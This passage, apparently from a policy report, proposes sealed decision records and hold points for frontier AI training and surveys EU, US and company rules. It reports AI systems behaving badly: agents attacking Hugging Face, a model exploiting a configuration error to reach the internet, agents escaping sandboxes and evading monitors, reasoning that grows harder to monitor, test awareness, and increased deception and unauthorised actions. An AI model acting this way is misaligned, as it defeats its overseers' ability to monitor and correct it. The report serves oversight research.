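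Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author. Fourteen months later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that OpenAI had used a looped architecture in part of Astra. A looped network passes information through the same block of layers several times without writing anything between passes. According to Kahn, studies have found that such a network can match a standard transformer with 50% to 90% less computing power.

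Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the method and take it further. One critic, Peter Wildeford, pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the few ways to learn what happened when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

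On the day of Kahn's article, OpenAI reported a substantial fall in Astra's monitorability. Much of the fall came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence a monitor needed. Astra was also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When OpenAI told the models to follow rules such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model with this skill might also be able to hide its reasons from a monitor.

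OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the increase in control, and fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalised the reasoning directly. It found that control increased during reinforcement learning, along with Astra's ability to solve problems without writing reasoning. It is still investigating the cause and hopes to find out whether it can reverse the change "in future runs".

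OpenAI defended the release by pointing to better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reasonable kind of argument, and Korbak and colleagues would allow a similar trade of monitorability for better behaviour, though they had in mind only a small loss of monitorability. Good behaviour is also harder to confirm when the reasoning reveals less. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

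An option study could have compared several checkpoints from Astra's reinforcement learning. An earlier one would probably have had less control over its reasoning, but it might also have been less capable or behaved worse. A comparison of architectures should cover a standard transformer and looped designs of different sizes, with the expected saving and loss of readability for each. Pachocki has promised more details of the architecture. Unless they include documents written before the training run, outsiders will find it hard to tell which considerations shaped the choice and which OpenAI added after the criticism.

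OpenAI also says it will not accept further degradation beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. This could work as a hold point if the company sets a number for the limit before it trains the next model.

### How far the comparison with a reactor holds

An AI developer can undo some mistakes more easily than a reactor builder can. It can reload a checkpoint in minutes and lose only the training done since, whereas a builder can't return a site to its condition before the concrete was poured. The developer will probably also train a new model before long, and can then reconsider any safeguard it rejected because of the cost of retraining, just as a reactor company could separate its pumps in a second plant.

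Unlike concrete, a model can still be changed after it is made, so a routine update could accidentally remove a safeguard. Circuit breaking, for example, failed after training on harmless articles. A developer would therefore need to repeat its safety tests after each significant round of training, even if the new material seems unrelated to safety.

The second difference is that developers often can't work out an option's risks until they have trained a model with it. Engineers can calculate most of the effects of a fire in a pump room, but simple predictions about training can be wrong. Chen and colleagues built a classifier that scored highest in their tests on artificial documents. When they added it to their filter as a second check, the resulting model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false information about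 biology into the training text. Fine-tuning on these documents often increased the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge.

A record written before pretraining will contain forecasts, and it would be unfair to treat every wrong forecast as negligence. Small experiments can improve the forecasts. Rathi and Radford found a steady trend over a wide range of model sizes, and Anthropic found that deleting a GRAM module made more difference in larger models. But frontier models are probably far larger than any of these, so a team may have to approve a training run based on a trend in smaller models. The team could reduce the risk by stating in advance which results would make it stop, and by testing checkpoints during training.

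The third difference is that an inspector would find little relevant good practice to compare with a developer's choices. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers do some basic data filtering. OpenAI, for instance, has said it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the data for an open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer that mentions filtering gives precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. Their co-author Stella Biderman calls the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), and attributes this to competition and worries about copyright.

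An inspector could therefore reasonably ask why a company had not filtered its data at all, but would struggle to say whether a particular filter was good enough. The inspector would have even less basis for judging whether a model's reasoning was readable enough. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to agree on standard measures of readability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to the news about Astra by urging Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications".

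## What frontier developers are already required to record

Developers have no agreed standard for how readable a model's reasoning should be, but laws and company policies already require them to record some of their decisions. One can compare these rules with a good engineering decision record by asking whether the developer must record the options it rejected, whether it must give reasons, when the record must exist, and who can read it.

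### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes the most explicit duty. Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The Act's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the contents, which include the architecture and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". As written, this requirement is more specific than Conditions 6 and 23 of a British nuclear site licence.

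A developer can give a reason for its choice without mentioning any alternative. If it trained its model on unfiltered biology papers, it could write that it wanted the model to be useful to scientists. That might be true, but a reader would not learn that filtering was possible or how little it would have cost.

The European Commission's *Annex 4*, the equivalent list for high-risk AI systems, also covers "the decisions about any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions a provider adopted to comply with the Act. A provider can hardly describe a trade-off without saying what it gave up. The passage on design choices in Annex XI does not mention trade-offs, although many high-risk systems may be built on one general-purpose model.

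The Act sets no deadline for recording each choice, so a reason written the week before release satisfies Annex XI just as well as one written before pretraining.

Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, but Meta refused. The Code's standard documentation form has a field for how and why the developer made its key design decisions in training, with a recommended length of about 200 words. By comparison, EDF and AREVA devoted a whole chapter to the design history of the EPR and still left out the costs and dates that a reader would need to check it.

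Signatories complete the form by the time they release the model and keep earlier versions for ten years after release. An inspector can use these versions to check whether a company's reasons have changed since it first filled in the form, but not whether they changed before then.

For the most capable models, signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a safety and security report, normally by the release date. It must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what could undermine that conclusion, how the developer decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The report is much fuller than the form, but it mainly covers the decision to go ahead. Unlike a company demonstrating ALARP, a developer can show that the remaining risk is acceptable without considering what more it could do to reduce it.

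The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials who receive a vague rationale can now ask for a better one, but outsiders can't because the documentation remains confidential.

### American laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, came into force in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. They do not have to explain how they designed the model.

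Two lesser provisions matter more for record-keeping. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This is close to a decision record, with a date and a reason, although it applies to the company's rules rather than its models. A developer may also redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material from the published version, but it must keep the full text for five years, so it could not quietly rewrite the redacted passages during that time.

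SB 53 also covers some risks that arise before a model is released. By default, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records until five years after withdrawing the model. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

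In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company has supported both of these laws and Illinois's SB 315. Lehane urges other states to converge on the same safeguards so that Congress can eventually adopt them nationally. If they all converge on California's version, developers will be able to comply everywhere without recording any rejected options.

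Lehane also calls for mandatory federal rules. The company's plan for them includes testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, but he does not mention records of design choices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026.

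A government can also obtain internal records by suing. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described a July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state will presumably ask for internal documents from before the incidents. OpenAI's engineers may then become as cautious about what they write as the staff at General Motors.

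### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the California law and the European Code. OpenAI documents in a report why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether to update the report.

The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. A model OpenAI holds back might therefore never get a full report, even though other developers could learn a lot from a detailed account of why a company rejected a finished model.

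OpenAI sets in advance the test results that would indicate that a model may have reached a higher tier of risk. This is like fixing the weights in an optioneering study before anyone has seen the scores. But the final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the company can depart from what the results indicate. It probably needs some discretion, since tests can overstate or understate risk. An outsider would need a record of each departure and the reason for it to judge whether it was justified or merely convenient.

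When OpenAI (2026) announced this framework in May, it said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Under the older framework, staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders. If a capability reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well as at release.

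Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its planned safety work. The roadmap has some of the advantages of a registered trial, because anyone can later compare what Anthropic did with what it planned. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework provides for safety case reviews before the company launches models with certain dangerous capabilities and before some large internal deployments.

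| Rule | Rejected options | Reasons | When the record must exist | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Not mentioned | For key design choices | No deadline for each choice | EU and national authorities, on request |
| EU Code, safety report | Not required | For accepting the risk and going ahead | Normally by release | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | For changes to the framework | Within 30 days of a change | The public |
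| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Not mentioned | For accepting the risk | Before release, in most cases | Company reviewers and regulators; the public sees some details |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Not their purpose | For the overall assessment of risk | At intervals | The public, with redactions |

The table lists what the rules require, and a conscientious company could record much more. But the gap shown in the first column is serious, because a company under pressure is most likely to leave out what nobody has asked it to record.

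### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a much earlier record. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behaviour appears as models become more capable.

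The business journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese article on the proposal, describes how the process would work:

1. The training team writes a safety case that covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to it.
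4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a head or vice-president of research, and each of them can veto the run.
5. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissent report is the most promising part. The training team has usually taken a position by the time it writes a safety case and will tend to defend it, like the participants in Tetlock's experiment, so someone else should look for the weaknesses. A good dissenter would also ask what the team could have done instead, and the answer would record a rejected option. OpenAI could make this more reliable by requiring the report to name at least one safer alternative.

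The individual vetoes are also better than a majority vote, because the head of safety can stop a run that everyone else wants. But all the reviewers work for the company, and those who run research have their own reasons to want the results. OpenAI tries to correct for this by holding the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case, and by including safety in performance reviews.

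Bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee would have access to the safety cases, and auditors could see enough to check them. OpenAI would also store records of its agents' interactions in a form that nobody can alter. This would help investigators reconstruct what an agent did. It would help less in explaining why managers approved the run, unless OpenAI also stored the safety case, the dissent report and the responses this way.

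The main limitation is that the process applies only after pretraining. It could still catch risks that arise during reinforcement learning, such as Astra's growing control over its written reasoning. But a developer writing a safety case at that stage could correctly say that it is too late to filter the pretraining data.

OpenAI has since put at least part of the plan into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. These reviews look much like hold points, but they are less binding than ONR's because OpenAI decides what passes and says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group.

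### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI had already stopped work twice when it made the proposal public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August.

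OpenAI used the two-week pause to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and says the higher security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A developer can therefore stop for a safety review without ruining its business, although two weeks is much less time than a nuclear licensing decision takes.

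OpenAI said it would run smaller experiments and gather "more evidence of alignment" before resuming the largest run. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, so a reader of the August announcement could not have predicted when the run would resume.

The second pause came only weeks later. A research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

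OpenAI learned from this pause, and it is reassuring that the company looked for faults beyond the one that caused the incident. But the August improvements had evidently missed some serious problems, so it is more important to know why the company thought those improvements were sufficient when it restarted its largest run.

OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The announcement may have been an accurate summary of what managers knew on 1 October. To confirm this, a reviewer would need the safety case or other approval document from that day, with any doubts staff had raised.

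The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, had reported further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Embedded evaluators

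METR and Redwood could report those vulnerabilities because OpenAI had given them access. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names the first four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

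| Assessor | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results, safety case documents |
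| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems |

Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety case documents, so people outside the company will read at least part of the new records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot lasts six weeks. The two organisations intend to hold a second assessment in early 2027, where OpenAI would explain how test results affect its model release decisions. That would be the closest thing to an outside review of the company's decisions. For now, as thezvi complains, none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

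The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor who sees a safety case but not the discussion behind it would probably miss a false reason like the one that staff correspondence exposed in the American census case.

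Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but it can't publish the statement unless it establishes the fact independently. Readers will at least know where the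 gaps are, which they can't learn from most company reports.

Investigators may be as short of time as they are of access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete. Complete logs of agents' actions are valuable, but a few pages written by the people who approved the work would have shown the investigators where to look first.

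In October, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement with METR that includes office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, one of these categories is model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason for this, but the exception also prevents outside review of one of the least reversible design choices.

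OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. Outsiders cannot easily judge the dismissals, but if the three are right about this fear, the next dissent reports may be rather mild.

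### Open logs

Some teams have published far more detailed records of how they trained a model. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with a logbook in which its engineers had noted crashes, changes of settings and the reasons for trying them. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. The team also recorded options that it abandoned. For example, it switched to a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but progress soon stalled and it switched back.

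The logbook is good evidence that busy engineers can record decisions as they make them. But most entries are about keeping the run going rather than safety, and Meta was not trying to protect a commercial lead with this model.

At Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, researchers open a public page stating an experiment's aim or hypothesis, then submit the code for review before running it. Failed experiments are therefore recorded too, and nobody can later claim to have expected a different result. When sudden jumps in error disrupted the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the team described both the remedies that failed and the one that worked, which was to change part of the architecture mid-run.

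## How a decision-record requirement for frontier models could work

Marin's researchers can publish their experiments as they go because they have no commercial lead to protect. A decision-record rule for frontier developers would have to work even though they keep most of their research secret. Nobody appears to have published such a rule in full, but under several proposals developers would write down their safety reasoning before a model is finished.

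### Safety cases during development

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the practice of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to frontier AI. It criticizes most work on frontier safety cases for justifying a model only after development. Under that approach, a company tests the finished model, finds nothing alarming and concludes that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but to justify an engine's safety they rely mainly on the decisions they made throughout its design.

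Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the model. It would cover choices such as whether to change pretraining to limit knowledge of weapons, and whether to develop an architecture whose reasoning is harder to read. They recommend hazard logs, the ALARP principle and a named risk owner who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They ask the developer to document everything it did to reduce that risk, but do not ask for a record of the options it rejected.

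Their worked example illustrates the gap. They note that a model learns about weapons from its pretraining data, and that developers cannot completely design this out because there is so much data. They then move on to training with human feedback, and to a further method for harmful requests that still succeed. The example is short, but it leaves out the benefits and drawbacks of partially filtering that data. A decision record would have to list partial filtering as an option.

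Other proposals differ mainly in timing. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest that a developer write a safety case before a major decision and have an independent party review it. They mostly discuss release, but say a safety case could also inform a decision to start a training run. In their sketch, the case lapses once the model improves by more than a stated margin, and the developer must write a new one.

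The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has described a safety case that evolves throughout development. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes engineers consulting such a safety case when deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with stealing from a bank. Researchers at the institute have also proposed splitting the safety case into parts, such as a "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues object that this separates decisions that affect one another. The objection is reasonable, because a team that expects the company to screen every request may see less need to filter the training data. Separate records could still support a single safety case if each one lists the later safeguards it relies on.

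In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices its builders make. He proposes five principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), one of them would require companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.

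| Proposal | When the developer writes | Rejected options |
|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 paper | Before a major decision, possibly including a training run | Not among the four parts of a safety case |
| Buhl and colleagues, AI Security Institute post | Throughout development | Not mentioned |
| Feakins and colleagues | From the start of development to retirement | Not required |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | Before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Could come up in the dissent report |
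| Amodei | Before training or internal use | Not among the five principles |

### Which decisions need a record

The requirement below was devised for this report and borrows from these works and from nuclear practice. Parts described as new are not based on any published proposal.

OpenAI's leaders want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says the leaders would base these levels on other tests and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. A company also has to choose its training data when it can only forecast how capable the model will be.

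The planned size of the training run is therefore a better trigger. Under a new rule, any run above a size set by the regulator would need a record of six decisions:

- which data to use in pretraining and annealing
- which architecture to use
- what reinforcement learning will reward, and what monitors will be able to see
- who may use the model inside the company, and with which tools
- whether to release the model, and in what form
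- whether to build on an existing model.

The last item matters because one pretraining run can lead to several products. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and more actions that users had not authorised. The company hopes to train new versions from the same base model. If it does, a decision to leave a subject in the pretraining data will carry over to each version. The developer would not have to repeat pretraining for each one, but it would have to recalculate whether doing so had become worthwhile, as a reactor company does when planning a second plant.

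With a fixed list of decisions that always need a record, a manager cannot avoid writing one by claiming that the options hardly differ in safety. Decisions not on the list would need a record only if the options differ in safety and reversing the choice later would cost more than 1% of the run's budget. That percentage is also new, and a regulator would have to adjust it with experience.

### A completed record

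Here is how a hypothetical company might record its choice about data filtering, with invented figures. The company plans a £100 million pretraining run and will use refusal training and screening whichever option it chooses. It values the harm from a biological attack at £10 billion and uses a disproportion factor of 10.

| Field | Entry | Origin of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | 14; sealed 2 February 2027. Final dataset due 1 March, pretraining due 5 April | Nuclear record-keeping; the link to training dates is new |
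| Question | How should we limit the help the model could give to someone making a biological weapon? | ONR's optioneering process |
| Options, safest first | (a) Discard every document containing a suspicious term. (b) Use a classifier to check those documents and discard the dangerous ones. (c) No filter | Stephens and Round's register |
| Extra cost compared with (c) | (a) £80 million, mostly lost sales to biologists. (b) £2.5 million | New as a compulsory field |
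| Risk without a filter | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 that the model gives decisive help to an attack while in service | Feakins and colleagues' risk assessment; the range is new |
| Expected effect | (a) prevents 60% of this harm, (b) prevents 50% | New |
| Decision and reasons | Choose (b). Option (a) costs more than its limit even at the highest risk. We cannot show that (b) does | Stephens and Round's register |
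| Dissent | A biologist outside the team expects the classifier to miss papers in other languages, so that (b) prevents only 25% | OpenAI's training guidelines |
| What would reopen the decision | A score above 30% on the weapons-knowledge test, where guessing scores 25%, after a fifth of pretraining | Adapted from Buhl and colleagues' 2024 sketch |
| People responsible | Proposed by the head of data, approved by the head of safety, who accepts the remaining risk | ONR's approval roles; Feakins and colleagues' risk owner |
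| Replaces | Nothing | Nygard's software records |

The expected harm without a filter is between £0.1 million and £10 million. At the top of this range, option (a) prevents £6 million of harm, so the company must spend up to £60 million on it. It costs £80 million, so the company can refuse it. Option (b) prevents up to £5 million of harm, which gives a limit of £50 million. This is far above its cost, so the company must adopt it. The dissenting biologist's figure would halve the limit, but the company would still have to adopt option (b).

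At the bottom of the range, the limit for (b) is only £0.5 million, so the company could refuse the filter. The requirement therefore needs a rule for uncertain estimates. A sensible rule, in keeping with HSE's caution about such estimates, would let a company reject a safer option only if the option's cost exceeds the limit throughout the range.

Adding the filter after pretraining would cost £102.5 million because it would require a second run. An auditor could see from the record that the same filter would have cost £2.5 million in February.

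### Sealing and holding the records

A developer could keep its decision records in write-once storage, which OpenAI recommends for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It would also link the records' digital fingerprints in a chain and send each new fingerprint to the regulator the day it seals the record.

Each record should include a long random number. Without it, a rival who obtained the fingerprint of a short record could guess the record's contents and check the guess by computing its fingerprint.

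The full records would stay with the company, where government inspectors and embedded evaluators could read them. thezvi also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could help by agreeing on a common format for the records, but it should not hold the only outside copy of the fingerprints, because the companies would have founded it. It would be safer for a government agency to hold a copy.

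### Hold points

| Before the company starts | Question to answer | Closest published proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Building the pretraining dataset | Has the team shown that no safer data or architecture is reasonably practicable? | Amodei's risk assessment before training |
| Each large stage of reinforcement learning | Is the model's reasoning still above the readability limit the team set? | OpenAI's training safety case |
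| Internal use | Has the model passed the tests the team fixed in advance? | OpenAI's safety review |
| Using the model to develop its successor | Have outside evaluators finished checking it? | Amodei's waiting period |
| Release | Does the safety case agree with the records? | OpenAI's safety review; the comparison is new |

The earliest hold point comes before the team builds the dataset, because by the first day of pretraining, adding a filter might cause weeks of delay. The regulator would have ten working days to check that the record lists a safer option and gives the costs of the rejected ones. It could stop the run if the record was inadequate or the company had rejected a clearly reasonable option. The ten-day review period is new, but Amodei also wants a power to block training in some circumstances.

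Hold points need limits that the company sets before it sees the results. Under OpenAI's guidelines, for example, developers should track how often a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set specific thresholds that block further progress.

Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. He compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. Either period would give evaluators time to read the decision records, though 14 days would leave little time for further tests if they find a problem.

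### Comparing the records with the safety case

Before release, an auditor would go through five steps:

1. Recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the regulator's copies.
2. Search contracts and computer logs for signs that the company acted before it sealed the record.
3. Match every safeguard and every rejected measure in the safety case to a record.
4. List any differences in the options, reasons, costs and estimates of risk.
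5. Check whether any result should have reopened a decision, and what the company then did.

The second step is easier for a training run than for most engineering projects, because the company's computers log when each job starts. The fourth step is where the auditor catches retrospective justification. If the invented company claims in its safety case that it rejected the strict filter to protect vaccine research, the auditor will see that the only reason recorded was lost sales.

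The company would publish the list of differences with its safety case, leaving out trade secrets. It could change its reasons as it learned more, but it would have to disclose the change, as in a registered clinical trial.

### Estimating risk before training

Much of the risk may be impossible to estimate before training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, and warns that relying on such cases may create a false sense of safety. A decision record that looks precise could have the same effect.

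Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases this problem, but it does so only if someone puts a finite value on the harm. If *B* is infinite, *C* can never exceed *D* × *B*, so the company could not refuse any safety measure, however expensive it was or however little it reduced the risk. The regulator would have to set a finite value for all companies or impose outright limits on such risks.

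For more ordinary risks, a company can avoid much of the guesswork by calculating the point at which its decision would change. In the invented record, the filter costs £2.5 million and prevents half the harm. Its cost reaches the limit when the expected harm is £0.5 million, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of decisive help. The company should therefore filter unless it can show that the risk is below 1 in 20,000, which it may be able to do without knowing the true risk.

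Smaller training runs can narrow the range. OpenAI relied on them while its largest run was on hold in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The team could record which small runs it will do first and what results it expects. Comparing these forecasts with the results over several models would show how far to trust the next forecast.

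A decision-record requirement does not help with a danger nobody has imagined, because the team cannot list options for reducing it. A record made at the time would at least show that the team had not considered the danger, so nobody could later claim that the team had knowingly accepted the risk.

### Experiments and decisions by agents

A laboratory may run thousands of small experiments, and writing a record for each would take time that researchers could spend on safety. Most of these experiments do not need a record, because the requirement covers what goes into a large run. The team would record its choice of architecture for that run and refer to the relevant experiments, whose settings and results its computers should already have logged.

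AI agents make the problem harder because they can take many decisions that no person sees. OpenAI suggests using agents, along with manual review, to clean up training datasets. An agent cleaning a biology dataset might decide whether to keep each of a million documents in a day.

The company could record the rule the agent follows, and have the agent log each document to which it applies the rule. A person would approve the rule and check a random sample of the results. If the agent gets 1% of the documents wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one mistake is

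1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake, and it could easily miss a few exceptionally dangerous papers. The team would need to search for those separately.

An agent should not be able to change the question, the criteria or the disproportion factor. If it proposes changing any of them, a named person should have to approve a new record. Otherwise the company could blame a poor decision on a system that has no legal responsibility for it.

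### Trade secrets and liability

A complete record of how a company chose its architecture would be very useful to a competitor and would also interest foreign governments. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants stronger protection for models' parameters and for confidential information about algorithms, as part of his plan to preserve the American lead over China. A government archive of every laboratory's records would be an obvious target for spies.

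To protect company secrets, the regulator would hold only fingerprints of the records, and inspectors would read the records at the company. Inspectors could still leak some secrets. Anthropic already withholds its architectures from METR, so developers might accept the requirement for architecture decisions only if a few government inspectors with security clearance read those records.

Liability is harder to deal with. Under Amodei's proposal, the new safety rules would add to existing liability law, so a company that followed them could still be liable for harm. If its records showed that it had rejected a cheap safeguard, an injured person's lawyer could use them against it, even if it had complied fully with the record-keeping rules. Engineers might respond by writing records in the cautious, empty wording that General Motors encouraged.

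The requirement is, in a sense, supposed to make a company worry about having to explain itself if it skips a £2.5 million filter without a good reason. But a company shouldn't be worse off for listing more options than its competitors, so legislators would need to ensure that merely listing a safer option doesn't count against it. A careful company could also use its records to prove that a safeguard which looks obvious after an accident had seemed ineffective at the time.

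### Invented reasons

People can write plausible reasons for a decision they have already made, and language models make this much easier. A manager could ask a model for six options, a cost table and a thoughtful dissent, and have a convincing record within minutes.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety", which appears in the official inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan, for safety cases that merely confirm what a company wants to do. They also cite a more basic criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

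A decision record should depend as little as possible on persuasive writing. Costs, test results and forecasts are harder to invent than reasons because an auditor can compare them with invoices, computer logs and what happened later. The dissenting view in the record should come from a named person who did not help write the proposal and whom the auditor can interview.

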